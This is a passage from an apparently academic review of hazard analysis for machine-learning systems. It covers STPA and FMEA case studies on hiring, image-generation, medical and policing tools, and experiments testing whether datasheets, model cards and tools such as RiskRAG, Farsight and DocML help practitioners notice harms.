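STPA is meant to also catch hazards that an FMEA of the hiring tool could miss because they arise while every step works as designed. The analyst starts by listing losses, meaning damage the system could do to anything someone values. Qualified applicants could miss out on jobs, the company could miss out on good workers, and applicants could lose their privacy. Next, the analyst draws the system boundary around whatever the designers can control. The company controls its application form and cut-off score, but not how many people are looking for work. Inside the boundary, the analyst looks for hazards, such as the tool ranking people returning to work by the length of their career break when its training data includes hardly any long breaks.

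The analyst then draws a control diagram, which shows who or what controls what. A controller may be a person, a team or a piece of software. Downward arrows represent control actions, such as the personnel department setting the cut-off score, and upward arrows represent feedback, such as managers' ratings of new staff. Each controller has a "process model", a representation of the thing it controls, which may be wrong. The hiring tool's diagram is missing a feedback arrow, because the company learns how its new staff turn out but hears nothing more about the people it rejected.

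For each control action, the analyst asks when it would be unsafe to take it, leave it out, mistime it, stop it too soon or continue it too long. Here, one unsafe control action is the tool rejecting an applicant whose career break is longer than almost any in the training data. Finally, the analyst writes loss scenarios to explain how this could happen. Recruiters might have heard that the tool is part of the campaign for returners, assume that somebody tested it on returners, and so never check its rejections. The analyst then uses that scenario to write a requirement, such as having a person read every application with a break of more than a year.

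| Step | Written facts the analyst needs | What the analyst can't do without them |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | Purpose: everyone the tool affects, including people it rejects | Ask what those people stand to lose |
| System boundary | Purpose and model space: where the tool runs and who supplies the model | Separate hazards the team can control from those it can't |
| Hazards | Purpose and data: who will apply and who is missing from the training data | Get beyond "the tool is inaccurate" to the people it is inaccurate for |
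| Control diagram | Purpose and model space: who may overrule the tool and what it has permission to do | Tell whether the recruiter or the tool really decides |
| Unsafe control actions | Purpose and data: the conditions in which the tool will act | Say when an ordinary action becomes unsafe |
| Loss scenarios | Model space: why the team chose these inputs and settings | Trace an unsafe action to a decision somebody could change |

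STPA does not score likelihood, which spares the analyst some guesswork but can leave a team with a long list of findings and little idea which to address first.

### Text-to-image models, from training data to storyboard

In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied both methods to models that generate pictures from written prompts. They analysed three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with safety filters in a public demo, and using the demo to make a storyboard for a client's video. They held workshops with 15 artists, interviewed eight people who had worked on developing or evaluating such models, and read what developers had published. The lead researcher spent 10 to 12 hours on each of the six analyses.

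| Stage | Failure modes from FMEA | Unsafe control actions from STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with filters | 14 | 16 |
| Making a storyboard | 11 | 9 |

Some problems appear on both lists, so there are fewer distinct problems than the lists' combined total. The second-stage problems included filters that let harmful prompts through or that work well for one social group but badly for another. The third-stage problems included an artist being unable to enter prompts in her own language and a client explaining too late what the video is for.

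The first stage comes closest to testing a data record. Developers publish little about how they prepare training data, so Rismani and colleagues took the steps from a data card, a document similar to a datasheet, for the model Parti. The card describes six steps, which remove sensitive records, non-English text, "adult" images, text associated with those images, captions that match their pictures poorly, and text that is mostly numbers. The researchers asked how each step could fail. Ten of the resulting failure modes concerned performance, such as a dataset too small to produce good images, and twelve had clear social or ethical implications.

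One of the twelve hazards was, as far as the researchers knew, new. A filter for non-English text might also remove new English words, or words that only certain social groups use. The model would then be bad at drawing what those words describe, and artists from those groups might stop using it. A reader could easily miss this when reading the data card. The researchers found it by asking what unintended effects the filter might have, and they didn't need to know how the model worked. The dataset already existed, so they were too late to change it, but a team that wrote down the same six steps before running the filters could have asked the same question.

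The scores also show how an FMEA can mislead. The researchers gave a missing filter for sensitive data the maximum severity of 10, because the model might reproduce that data. They scored occurrence at 4 and detection at only 2, since the development team would check for the filter before training. This gave a risk priority number of 80, while removing too much harmless data scored 112 (8 × 7 × 2). A team working down the list would therefore deal with a dataset that was too small before a model that might reveal private information. A filter that caught only some of the sensitive data scored 315, which is more useful to know, since checking that the filter exists would miss this failure. It would be sensible to review the most severe failures separately, whatever their risk priority numbers.

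With STPA, the researchers found more problems in how people worked together. The ethics and safety team might send its filter requirements too late for the product team to use them. The product team might never see what the filter on finished images was blocking, and so set the wrong limits on the model. Outsiders are unlikely to learn of such problems from published research, because companies keep their internal processes confidential.

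Rismani and colleagues did not analyse the model's architecture, because they found it hard to break into components or draw as a control structure. Their study is therefore much more informative about records of data and purpose than about why a team chose one model over another.

### Treating development decisions as control actions

In another study from the same year, *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues did consider the choice of model. They applied STPA to a score that estimates a patient's risk of misusing prescription drugs and to face recognition for police investigations. They had no direct access to the drug score, the police version of the face-recognition system or either system's data, and worked from user manuals, patents, legal documents, government testimony and other people's research.

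The drug score, produced by machine learning, was a major part of the prescription monitoring programme in 26 states and the District of Columbia. Its stated goals were to reduce opioid addiction and prevent overdoses, but Jatho and colleagues concluded that developers had optimised it to reduce drug diversion, the illegal distribution or misuse of prescription drugs. These aims can conflict. A doctor worried about her own prescribing record may refuse a patient with a high score, and a patient in severe pain may then buy a more dangerous drug on the street.

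This is the comparison of purpose with target from the hiring example. Jatho and colleagues write that they found the mismatch in the first steps of the analysis using STPA, and acknowledge that others had already discovered it through substantial research. They had read some of the research on such scores before they started, so it's hard to know whether they would have noticed the mismatch without it. They also observe that overdose deaths rose while prescribing fell. That fits their concern, but it can't establish what effect the score had, because so many other things affect overdoses.

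Their more original step was to treat the development team as a controller and its decisions as control actions. For the drug score, these included defining the problem, setting the objective and choosing the data and input features. They judged that a bad choice of objective, dataset or features could lead to any hazard on their list except a leaked score. This is a good reason to document those decisions early, but it is less helpful for choosing which hazard to work on, because almost every decision is linked to almost every hazard.

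The analysis of face recognition found 21 hazards and 32 unsafe control actions. Several of these concern the model space, such as a network that is too simple or too complex, an objective that doesn't match the task, or a badly chosen threshold for declaring a match. Others concern purpose, such as defining the problem only after building the model, or leaving out measures of social and ethical success.

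The number of people a system is used on also belongs in the purpose statement. Jatho and colleagues calculate that a system with 99.9% accuracy, used once on each of about 5.4 million adults in New York City, would misidentify 5,400 of them. A model card could report the accuracy, but an analyst would also need to know how widely the police meant to use the system to estimate how many people it would misidentify.

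### A version of STPA for AI

Rismani and colleagues have since used their experience with three systems to write PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), a guideline for applying STPA to AI, which they revised in 2026. One of the three, the storyboarding case, reuses the STPA half of the text-to-image study, so the new evidence comes from the other two, which are medical systems.

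One of the systems analysed, under development at a hospital in the Netherlands, warns of sepsis in premature infants. The lead analyst relied mainly on a published paper about the system and also talked to people who had built it. Doctors were not yet using its warnings, so part of the analysis concerned simulated use. The hazards in data collection included mislabelled records, too few records and poor anonymisation. A subtler hazard was that the data might contain features that exist only because a doctor already suspected sepsis.

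That hazard is easy to see when the team compares the tool's purpose with its data. The tool is meant to warn doctors before they suspect a problem. Suppose the training data included a blood test that doctors order only when they are worried. The model could then learn to detect the doctors' concern. It would do well when tested on past patients but be of little use on the ward, because its warnings would come after doctors already suspected a problem. The team could find this out before training if the data record included the reason for each measurement as well as its value.

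In model development, the hazards included poor accuracy, outputs that doctors can't interpret, and inadequate testing for privacy and fairness. On the ward, a doctor might misunderstand a warning, prescribe antibiotics to an infant who doesn't need them, or diagnose sepsis too late. The analyst listed 33 unsafe control actions across the three stages.

The other medical system would set insulin doses automatically for people with diabetes. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. The lead analyst met regularly over several months with two researchers in the field, one of whom had worked on dosing algorithms. The hazards for the device itself were a dose that is too large and a dose that is too small. The analysts found 17 unsafe control actions that could lead to these hazards, such as the software relying on a faulty sensor,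 and none was directly a social or ethical matter.

They reached a different result when they moved the boundary to the design of the algorithm. A narrow or biased training environment could leave out people from under-represented groups, and the software would then learn doses that don't suit them. Clinical trials often exclude people with other illnesses and people from minorities, so standard doses may not suit them either. The system was built partly to address this problem, so it could fail the people it was meant to help. Someone who analysed only the finished device would have found no ethical problem. The guideline leaves the choice of boundaries to the analyst, so it is important to record that choice and the reasons for it.

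Rismani and colleagues made fairly modest changes to STPA. They count poor performance and social harms, such as a loss of diversity in generated images, as losses alongside death and injury. They draw boundaries around the work of developing and using a system, because developers control the data and the design but have much less control over what a model learns. They allow a component to change roles in the control diagram. They also add loss scenarios in which retraining, an update or a new use changes what the system can do while the safeguards stay the same. For these scenarios, a team needs dated records to know which safeguards it designed for an earlier version.

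### A register of hazards by stage

A team can start from a list of known hazards instead of working them out from scratch. In *AI Hazard Management* (2023), Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, most of whom worked at Siemens, collected 24 hazards from the literature and assigned each to one or more stages of development. At each stage, a team picks out the hazards that could apply, decides how much of each it can tolerate, reduces those that exceed the limit, and documents its reasons. They define a hazard as any root cause of risk, which is broader than Leveson and Thomas's definition, so the list includes hazards such as insufficient documentation and a poor understanding of the data.

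Sixteen of the 24 hazards can arise during scoping or data preparation, before anyone trains a model. The proportion partly reflects what the researchers chose to list, but it suggests that a review at the end of development would come late for many familiar problems. One of the 16 is a poor choice of model. Schnitzer and colleagues say this can't be measured with a formula, and suggest that developers write down their reasons so that a second person can check them. Documenting the model space in this way would itself be a safety measure.

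The researchers illustrated the method with a neural network that detects a type of electrical fault in power grids. Such faults can start wildfires and are hard for experts to identify. The researchers simulated the method's use by interviewing the lead data scientist and domain expert for a total of four hours; nobody used it while building the network. They reported on four of the 24 hazards.

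The analysts ruled out discriminatory bias, one of the hazards in the register, because the data contained only voltage and current measurements. Under changes in the data over time, they noted that the network might perform less well in a grid with a different climate. If the training data came mostly from one region, households elsewhere might therefore get worse protection from fire, which could be discriminatory even though no record mentions a person. Whether this would happen is unknown, but neither the kind of data nor the list of locations rules it out. A register helps a team remember known problems, but a team that considers the entries one at a time can miss a hazard that involves two of them.

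### Would the analysts have found these hazards anyway?

Researchers led nearly all of this work, rather than product teams preparing for a launch. They chose systems they could get information about, and they had a professional interest in showing that the methods could be used on AI. A product team would know its own system better, but might have less time and less freedom to write down the problems it found. Whether practitioners like FMEA and STPA is a separate question from whether the methods help them find hazards.

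The studies usually had no comparison group. Nobody gave a second team the same documents and the same 10 to 12 hours and simply asked it to think about what might go wrong. The text-to-image study does compare FMEA with STPA, but one person led both analyses, so the second could have benefited from the first. An experienced engineer might have thought of many of the same hazards in much less time without a formal method.

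The quality of a hazard list is also hard to judge. The researchers compared their hazards with published work and asked experts about them. These checks can show that a hazard is plausible, but not how many serious hazards the researchers missed or how many of the listed ones would never matter. Rismani and colleagues admit in the text-to-image study that validation is hard when the failures haven't happened yet. For PHASE, Rismani and colleagues suggest having several analysts work on the same system and comparing their lists, which would at least show how much the results depend on the analyst.

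Most importantly, identifying a hazard does not remove it, and none of these case studies reports that a team changed a design or stopped a project because of the analysis. The filter for non-English text is good evidence that working methodically through a data record can reveal a new problem. But it is one example, and the study ends before anyone has to decide whether to fix the filter.

### Hazards that arise between components

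The case for STPA rests on the claim that safety is a property of the whole system. Jatho and colleagues argue that improving each component won't make machine learning safe, because accidents can result from interactions between components that all work properly. The Washington ferries, stranded by an anti-theft device that worked as intended, are an example. If this is right, someone could read an accurate and complete datasheet and model card and still miss the hazard.

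Rismani and colleagues point out that the sepsis-warning model could pass tests of accuracy and fairness and still contribute to a death. A doctor who trusts it too much may do nothing when it gives no warning about a sick infant. Another may have heard so many false alarms that she ignores a real one. Both dangers arise when an imperfect model combines with a doctor's habits, and a document that covers only the model will leave out those habits.

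This is a good argument against relying on component documents alone, but they are still useful. The researchers found the problem with the non-English filter by reading a data card. An analyst who draws a control diagram for the sepsis warning still needs to know how often the model is wrong, and a model card is the natural place to look.

A purpose statement can supply much of what the component documents lack, if it covers what people will do with the output. For the sepsis warning, it could include who receives an alarm, how quickly they have to respond and who finds out when the alarm was wrong. Whether doctors are free to ignore the warning may be the most important detail. Rismani and colleagues drew two control diagrams for this stage. One puts doctors at the top, because they may use the warning as they see fit. The other puts the software above them, because the hospital requires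 them to use it. The model and the data are the same in both, but a doctor would find it harder to stop an error in the second.

The supplement to PHASE also describes a loss scenario in which the product team doesn't make clear what the text-to-image demo is for or who will use it. The team responsible for ethics and safety falls back on generic guidelines and asks for filters that may remove images that matter to a particular culture. Nobody makes a technical mistake in this scenario, and a paragraph on the intended users could have prevented the problem.

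The purpose has to be defined narrowly enough to analyse, which is difficult for a general-purpose model. Rismani and colleagues found "use of the demo" too vague, because they couldn't tell which hazards anyone could control. They narrowed the purpose to making and sharing one particular output, such as a storyboard. They could then identify the prompts, the filters and the decision to publish as points where someone could prevent false or harmful content from spreading.

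Even a specific purpose statement is only a prediction about how people will behave. A hospital may write that doctors are free to ignore the warning but then question every doctor who does, and within a few months the doctors will be following it as if they had no choice. It would help to word the statement so that someone can check it, such as "doctors overrule the warning when their own examination contradicts it". A small supervised trial could test this. If doctors in the trial hardly ever overrule the warning, even when it is clearly wrong, the software effectively determines what they do, and the team should base its hazard analysis on that.

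## Experiments on whether documents help people notice problems

Unlike the hazard analyses, a few experiments have a comparison group. Researchers gave some people a document or documentation tool, gave others something else or nothing, and compared the problems each group raised.

Most of these experiments test the effect of reading documentation, but the hope is that designs will improve before launch largely because someone has to write it. Readers of a datasheet learn new facts, while its writer already knows most of them and benefits only if the datasheet's questions prompt some thought. Most of the experiments also measure whether people notice a problem, not whether they act on it.

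### A datasheet for face recognition

Boyd's doctoral dissertation, *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020), describes an experiment also published as an article in 2021. In July 2020, 23 machine-learning engineers each planned a project for a national chain of jewellery shops that wanted software to detect faces on its security cameras, and later to recognise repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. Each engineer received this brief and 171 photographs, supposedly a random sample from a larger dataset, and had about 25 minutes to work out whether and how to use the data while thinking aloud.

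Boyd had planted several ethical issues. About 71% of the photographs showed people who appeared to be men, and 89% showed people who appeared to be white, so a model trained on them might recognise other people less reliably. The brief raised questions about shoppers' privacy and about treating people as suspects before they had done anything. Boyd randomly chose 11 of the engineers to also receive a datasheet that she had filled in. The other 12 had only the brief and the photographs.

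In an interview afterwards, she first asked about each engineer's plan, then about what the model would be bad at, and only at the end about ethical or legal issues.

| When the engineer first raised an ethical issue | With a datasheet (11) | Without one (12) |
|---|---|---|
| While working, unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the question about ethics | 1 | 3 |
| In answer to the question about ethics | 2 | 5 |
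| Never | 1 | 0 |

So 64% of the engineers with a datasheet raised an issue unprompted, against 33% of the others. That is a large difference, but chance could easily produce it in groups this small. Fisher's exact test shows how easily. Suppose the datasheet made no difference, and the same 11 people would have spoken up whichever group they were in. The probability that exactly seven of those 11 would land in the datasheet group is

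C(11,7) × C(12,4) / C(23,11) = 330 × 495 / 1,352,078 ≈ 0.12

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. Adding the probabilities of every other split that is no more likely than this one, in either direction, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.22. In other words, a useless datasheet would produce a difference at least this striking more than one time in five.

The result is compatible with the datasheet having no benefit or a very large one. The 95% confidence interval for its effect (by Newcombe's method) runs from a decrease of 9 percentage points to an increase of 59 points in the share of engineers who spoke up. An experiment would need 40 to 45 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 30 points.

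What the engineers were looking at when they raised their first issue is better evidence than the totals that the datasheet helped. Four of the seven who raised an issue in the datasheet group were reading the datasheet at the time. The other three were looking at the brief or the photographs, as were all four engineers who raised an issue without a datasheet. The materials that both groups had therefore prompted 3 of 11 people with the datasheet and 4 of 12 without it, about the same rate, and the datasheet accounts for the other four. Some of those four might have noticed the same issue in the photographs a few minutes later.

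The datasheet made two of the problems easy to notice by naming them. It stated that the photographs reflected a website whose users were heavily male and white, and that the people in them had not necessarily agreed to publication. Two of the four engineers objected to the lack of consent as they read the passage that disclosed it. The other two began to wonder about bias while reading about how the photographs had been selected. The second case matters more for a data record because it suggests that a plain description of a dataset can reveal a problem even when the passage doesn't mention ethics. But in both cases the engineers had a well-informed and candid document, and a team that had never thought about consent would not have written the passage about it.

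One engineer never read the datasheet and was the only participant who never raised an issue. The comparison should still include this engineer, because people who skip documents may also be less interested in ethics, and some people will skip documents at work too. Excluding the engineer would barely change the result (p ≈ 0.20).

Boyd's statement that engineers with datasheets noticed issues "earlier" means only that more of them did so before the interview. She recorded times but didn't report how long engineers took to first recognize a problem, because she often couldn't tell when they had. Some mentioned a troubling use of face recognition without objecting to it, and only later made clear they saw a problem. The experiment also began with a finished dataset, so it can't show whether a datasheet would help a team still collecting photographs. It does cover the decision to use someone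 else's data, which a team can easily reverse before training.

Eight engineers had not raised any ethical or legal issues by the time Boyd asked about them in the interviews, and seven of them then named at least one. She suggests that some people without a datasheet may have noticed a problem but thought it was outside their task. If so, the datasheet worked partly by making it clear that such matters were relevant, and a question in a meeting might do the same with less effort. People may also have been readier to answer because the sessions took place during the protests that followed the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were constantly in the news.

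The recordings show that people can use the same document in different ways. One engineer skimmed the early answers and joked about not caring, but became uncomfortable about using the photographs after reaching the admission that nobody had analysed the effect on the people in them. A frank "no" was more useful to this reader than a reassuring paragraph. Another engineer assumed, because a datasheet existed, that someone had probably already discussed the ethical concerns. This engineer still read it critically, but a less careful reader might not have.

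The engineers found it harder to agree on a remedy than to notice a problem. Some wanted the mix of people in the photographs to match the shops' customers, some wanted equal numbers from each group, and one wanted the mix to match the criminal population. One engineer planned to darken the skin in existing photographs. Another considered doing this but dropped the idea because facial features also differ between groups.

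Four engineers considered replacing the dataset, and all four had a datasheet. That comparison alone gives a p-value of about 0.04, but it is one of many that someone could pick out after seeing the results. One engineer without a datasheet considered stopping the project altogether, a more drastic response to the same concerns. Including that engineer makes the split four to one and raises the p-value to 0.15.

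### Risk reports and the choice of a model

A better account of each model's risks might change which existing model a team chooses to build on. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *RiskRAG*, tested this with a system that drafts the risk section of a model card. RiskRAG takes a description of a model and searches 2,672 distinct risk sections from published model cards and 649 incidents from a public database for similar models and related incidents. It uses a language model to rewrite their documented risks for the model in question. It then links the risks to likely uses, adds possible remedies and ranks the risks by priority.

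The researchers designed the format with 16 AI developers over five rounds. The developers asked for concrete uses, because a label such as "text generation" didn't help them imagine what could go wrong. They also wanted remedies, a clear layout and some indication of which risks were serious.

In a first experiment, 50 developers imagined that they wanted to use a language model to help select job applicants, and wrote an email asking their manager to approve it. Each person saw a RiskRAG report on one model and the risk-related sections of the original model card for another, in random order. The researchers picked models with fairly detailed cards, which made it harder for RiskRAG to do better. On a five-point scale, developers rated RiskRAG higher than the original cards for covering a wide range of risks (4.46 against 3.40) and for offering clear remedies (4.08 against 3.08). They rated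 it only slightly higher for relevance to the hiring task (4.27 against 4.04), and that difference wasn't statistically significant. Overall, 74% preferred RiskRAG.

These are opinions about documents, and a longer list of risks can look thorough without being accurate. RiskRAG listed creating misleading images as a risk of one model that only interprets images. When the researchers compared its output with the risk sections of popular model cards, a version that drew on ten similar models found about three-quarters of the risks in the cards, but only about a fifth of the risks it produced matched any in the cards. Some of the extra risks were real ones that the developers had left out, and others were duplicates or belonged to a different model.

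The second experiment was closer to a real decision. Its participants were 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 people who worked in media and related fields. They chose between two models for a task such as subtitling broadcasts, and explained why. Then they read about an incident in which a similar system had caused harm, read a risk report on each model, and chose again. Everyone did this twice with different pairs of models, once with RiskRAG reports and once with the original cards.

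Three of the researchers scored the final explanations. With RiskRAG, developers identified more risks (p = 0.041), proposed more remedies (p = 0.021) and justified their choice better (p = 0.011). Designers identified more risks and justified their choice better, but did not propose significantly more remedies. Media workers also improved, but not by a statistically significant amount. This is good evidence that people who read a specific, well-organised account of a model's risks can give better reasons for choosing it, but weaker evidence that they notice risks for themselves, since the report had just listed them.

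RiskRAG had a small effect on whether people changed their choice of model. After reading the reports, 82% of developers switched models with RiskRAG and 76% with the original cards, a difference of about two people out of 38. Among designers, the figures were 70% and 62%, a difference of about three people out of 40. Media workers showed no such increase. Most people switched whichever report they read, perhaps because they had all just learned of an alarming incident. Switching was not necessarily an improvement, because the researchers had chosen pairs of models with similar strengths and risks.

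Developers and media workers became less confident after reading either kind of report. Their confidence fell further with RiskRAG, but the extra drop was well within what chance would produce. Rao and colleagues cite the loss of confidence as part of their evidence that RiskRAG made people more cautious, though the participants' comments about proceeding carefully support that conclusion better.

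### Listing harms while writing prompts

Many people now build AI products by writing instructions for a language model, often without any training in machine learning. For *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten people at Google who did this. None of the six without expertise in responsible AI usually thought about harms while writing a prompt.

Farsight is a tool that appears next to the prompt. It shows news reports of related incidents and uses a language model to suggest uses of the product, people it could affect and ways it could harm them. In the full version, users can explore these suggestions as a branching diagram, edit them and add their own. Farsight Lite shows only the alerts and a short list.

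The experiment had 42 participants, again from Google. Each first spent up to ten minutes listing possible harms from a tool that shortens emails, without help. They then worked on a detector of toxic text using Farsight, Farsight Lite or a written guide, with 14 people randomly assigned to each. The guide combined an existing set of questions about a product's purpose, uses and stakeholders with a list of 20 types of harm, so it was the closest thing in the experiment to a documentation template. Finally, everyone listed possible harms from a tool that summarises articles, again without help.

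| Tool used in the middle task | Average change in the number of harms listed unaided |
|---|---|
| Farsight | +2.42 |
| Farsight Lite | +3.00 |
| Written guide | −0.14 |

The increases with Farsight and Farsight Lite were more than one standard deviation (1.21 and 1.27), which is very large by the usual conventions. The researchers tested whether each group's change differed from zero, not whether the groups differed from one another. Still, it is encouraging that two groups improved and the third did not, and the improvement was in identifying harms on their own, when they no longer had the tool.

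It is less clear whether the harms people listed were worth worrying about. Seven raters judged how likely and how severe the harms were, with three raters for each harm. They didn't know which tool each person had used. The average ratings did not change significantly in any group. If the averages really stayed the same while the lists grew, people also found more of the serious harms. But the raters barely agreed. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Ratings this inconsistent could easily have hidden a real rise or fall in likelihood or severity.

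Before using a tool, most people began with technical failures, such as a wrong summary. Afterwards, more of them began with someone using the product in a particular situation and asked who could be harmed. This shift also happened with the written guide, but less often than with Farsight. Some people who had used the guide described its list of harms as a mental checklist, even though their own lists had not grown. Wang and colleagues suspect that the guide was tiring to use, since three people listed fewer harms afterwards.

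Sensible questions in a template may therefore not be enough. Farsight gave people examples connected to what they were building, and many thought of new harms in response. When it listed teachers as a group that a maths tutoring app might affect, one participant immediately thought that teachers might struggle to fit the app into their lessons. A template could offer similar examples, but people might copy them instead of thinking for themselves.

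### Writing a model card

Bhat, Coursey and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of writing documentation in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (2022). They built DocML, which shows the sections of a model card beside the code while a data scientist works. It explains what each section is for, links to good examples and flags empty sections before the user exports the card.

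Sixteen people took part, eight with DocML and eight without. The researchers told everyone about model cards beforehand. All participants received code and a poor, incomplete model card. They first chose between two models and improved the card for the one they chose. They then built a new model with different inputs and updated the card to match. Each task took about 20 minutes.

Three of the eight people with DocML added something about ethics, and none of the eight without it did. Two of the three noted that the model used race and ethnicity as inputs. The third described the model's sensitive inputs and how the model might affect two particular groups. People without the tool wrote mainly about how they had trained and tested the model.

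Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.20 for three against none. The evidence is weaker still because a technical fault kept one of the three from using DocML until the end of the second task, so the tool may have had little influence on what that person wrote.

The researchers had also put three factual errors in the original card that contradicted the code. Each group had eight people, so it could make up to 24 corrections. The group using DocML made nine and the group without it made ten. DocML may have persuaded people to write about more subjects, but there is no sign that it helped them find errors in the existing text. A team wanting to catch such errors would do better to check the card against the code line by line.

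Both groups wrote documentation, so the experiment compares writing with and without prompts and can't show what writing adds to doing the work alone. Writing an entry about race is also not the same as deciding what to do about it, since a data scientist can record that a model uses race and leave it in. Bhat and colleagues would have preferred to watch developers use the tool over a long period. They point out that a lab is a poor place to study reminders because participants have just heard about model cards.

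### What remains untested

The evidence is therefore strongest for reading documents. People who read a good document can raise problems they might otherwise have kept to themselves, and can better explain their choice of model. Farsight adds evidence that practice with relevant examples helps people think of more harms on their own. None of these experiments compares people who write a document with people who spend the same time thinking about the project without writing.

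Other research on writing documentation has not filled this gap. In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, 14 practitioners at a large technology company answered questions taken from datasheets. The study can show which questions people struggle with, but it had no comparison group to show what they would have noticed without the questions.

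The difference between reading and writing matters more now that language models can draft the documents. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) cites a study in which developers documented ethical issues selectively. An automatic draft might include issues they would have left out. But if documentation helps mainly by making developers stop and think, a developer who skims and approves a fluent draft will get little of that benefit. Researchers could test this by comparing developers who write their own answers with developers who edit a draft.

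To test whether people would act on a problem, the experiments asked what they would do or had them choose between two models in an exercise. Nobody had to delay a product or give up accuracy. Researchers can also measure what people build. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) had about 400 AI engineers each build an algorithm to predict people's performance in maths. They randomly varied the engineers' training data, incentives, awareness of ethical issues or technical knowledge, then examined the bias in the 8.2 million resulting predictions.

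Biased training data caused most of the bias. Better data helped directly, but about a third of its benefit came from engineers working harder and responding more to incentives. This supports documenting data early, while a team can still improve it. It doesn't show that documentation leads teams to improve their data, because the researchers supplied the better data.

### A trial of the full claim

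*A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) reviewed 37 publications that evaluate 27 such tools, including documentation templates. Most evaluations measured whether people found a tool easy to use, usually in small laboratory studies. Berman and colleagues argue that researchers should also test effectiveness, meaning whether using a tool causes its intended result. For records meant to expose hazards before launch, that result is a safer design.

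A suitable trial could have teams of two spend six weeks building the logistics company's hiring tool, with one member dealing with the client and the other with the data. All teams would get the same brief and the same 50,000 applications, and could question someone playing a shift manager. The researchers would plant eight hazards, each of which a team could remove by giving up a little accuracy or a few days. Some, like the shortage of people returning from career breaks, would be noticeable only when a team compared the tool's purpose with its data. Others would be hazards the template doesn't cover. The researchers should also include a few decoys, such as a difference between groups that the job justifies, to identify teams that object to everything.

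The researchers would randomly assign the teams to three groups:

- The first group writes a purpose statement, a data record and a record of the model space during framing, and updates them as the work goes on.
- The second writes the same records in the last week, just before the launch review.
- The third discusses the template's questions during framing and at the same later points as the first group, for as many hours, but writes no answers.

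Comparing the first two groups would show whether writing the records early helps. But the first group would also have thought about the questions early, and that alone might explain any benefit. The third group would show how much of the benefit comes from writing. That group needs the same questions because Boyd's interviews suggest that a question alone can bring out a great deal. The template, unlike her datasheet, must not name any of the planted hazards.

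The researchers would record every team's meetings and messages, and remove any mention of the template or of written records. Reviewers who don't know which group a team belongs to would then use this material to date when the team first recognised each hazard, and judge whether the decision behind it was still easy to reverse. They couldn't use the teams' written records for this, because the third group wouldn't have any and a team that writes more would appear to have noticed more. Nobody should ask the teams about hazards before the end, since asking would prompt them.

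The main result should be the number of planted hazards each team removed from the finished tool, which reviewers can mostly determine with tests written in advance. The reviewers would also judge any hazards that nobody planted, and the experience with Farsight suggests that they need clear definitions and practice on shared examples to do this. The three researchers who scored the explanations in the RiskRAG study held a practice session first and reached agreement of about 0.8, although counting the risks in a text is easier than judging how severe they are.

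The trial would need about 63 teams in each of two groups, or 378 people in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between the groups. Cowgill and colleagues recruited about as many people, though a six-week project would cost far more per person. Farsight's effect was more than one standard deviation, but it concerned harms that people listed within the same session. The effect on finished designs is likely to be smaller, because a team has to notice a hazard, agree on a remedy and accept its drawbacks.

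Teams should earn a bonus for accuracy and for finishing on time, so that mistakes and delays cost them money. The researchers should also replace one member of every team halfway through, so that each newcomer has to rely on the record or the remaining member's memory.

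## What teams do, and what published documents contain

The people in these experiments had a short exercise to complete and little else to think about. Developers at work have a launch date and other projects, and often nobody has asked them to write anything down. Some researchers have interviewed and surveyed developers about what they do. Others have counted what developers include in published documents, which is easier to do on a large scale but leaves out anything companies keep private.

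### Interviews about hazard analysis in 2022

Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies between June and August 2022. All of them worked on the social and ethical risks of AI, so they were better placed than most of their colleagues to look for hazards. Only two were engineers. People at four of the companies described a formal team or programme for ethical review. Some product teams skipped the review where it was optional.

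The interviewer explained FMEA and STPA in about five minutes each, using examples from outside AI, and asked participants how they might apply them. Most liked the structure, and many wanted to use it earlier in development. Some thought STPA's list of unsafe control actions would be most useful while designers could still turn it into requirements. These were first impressions from people with no background in safety engineering, so they are better evidence of interest in the methods than of how well the methods work.

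One research scientist's experience explains the wish to start earlier. To reduce a risk to a particular social group, a team often needs data that identify the group, or richer data than it has, but the people who collected the data usually had not planned for this. The scientist said the team might have guided the collection better if it had known beforehand. By the time the team knew about the hazard, the decision about what data to collect was hard to reverse.

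The same scientist found it "very difficult" to get people to write down a model of the entire system. STPA can't begin without one, because the control diagram has to show who controls what. The difficulty is partly that different groups build the parts and nobody is in charge of the whole. A product manager gave the example of a dataset for testing products, where it was unclear whether the research team or the product managers who use it should check that it represents the right people. An entry in a data record is likely to stay blank if each group expects the other to fill it in.

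Problems could remain unfixed even after somebody found them, because companies rewarded product teams for launching products and researchers for publishing papers. The people who raised ethical concerns mostly worked outside both groups and had to persuade them to act. One ethics analyst said it could be hard to get product teams to reduce a risk "because they just want to launch the product". Some remedies would have taken months or years, and the people who assessed a component did not always have the authority to change it.

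Interviewees also doubted that either method would work for a language model or image generator with no defined use, or with many. The later analysis of text-to-image models avoided this problem by covering only one use, making a storyboard, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't do that for every customer.

Martelaro and colleagues had more trouble finding people to interview. They approached 37 people, mostly through personal connections and referrals, and interviewed eight. Two asked to see the questions first to get approval to speak. The researchers suspected that the subject was sensitive because discussing known risks can create legal liability. Interviewees reported that some organisations had been discouraged from looking for hazards at all, to avoid culpability. A written record makes this fear worse, because a memo describing a hazard may later prove that the company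 knew about it.

Only one of the eight interviewees described a formal process that a company used and tracked. Teams listed hazards in spreadsheets and updated them by hand as the system changed. One company knew of specialised software but would not pay for it. One interviewee had devised a new method of hazard analysis and tried it at a company, which valued the thinking it prompted but found the method too complicated for the schedule. Another said the work never ended, because a team that finished reviewing a system had to start again.

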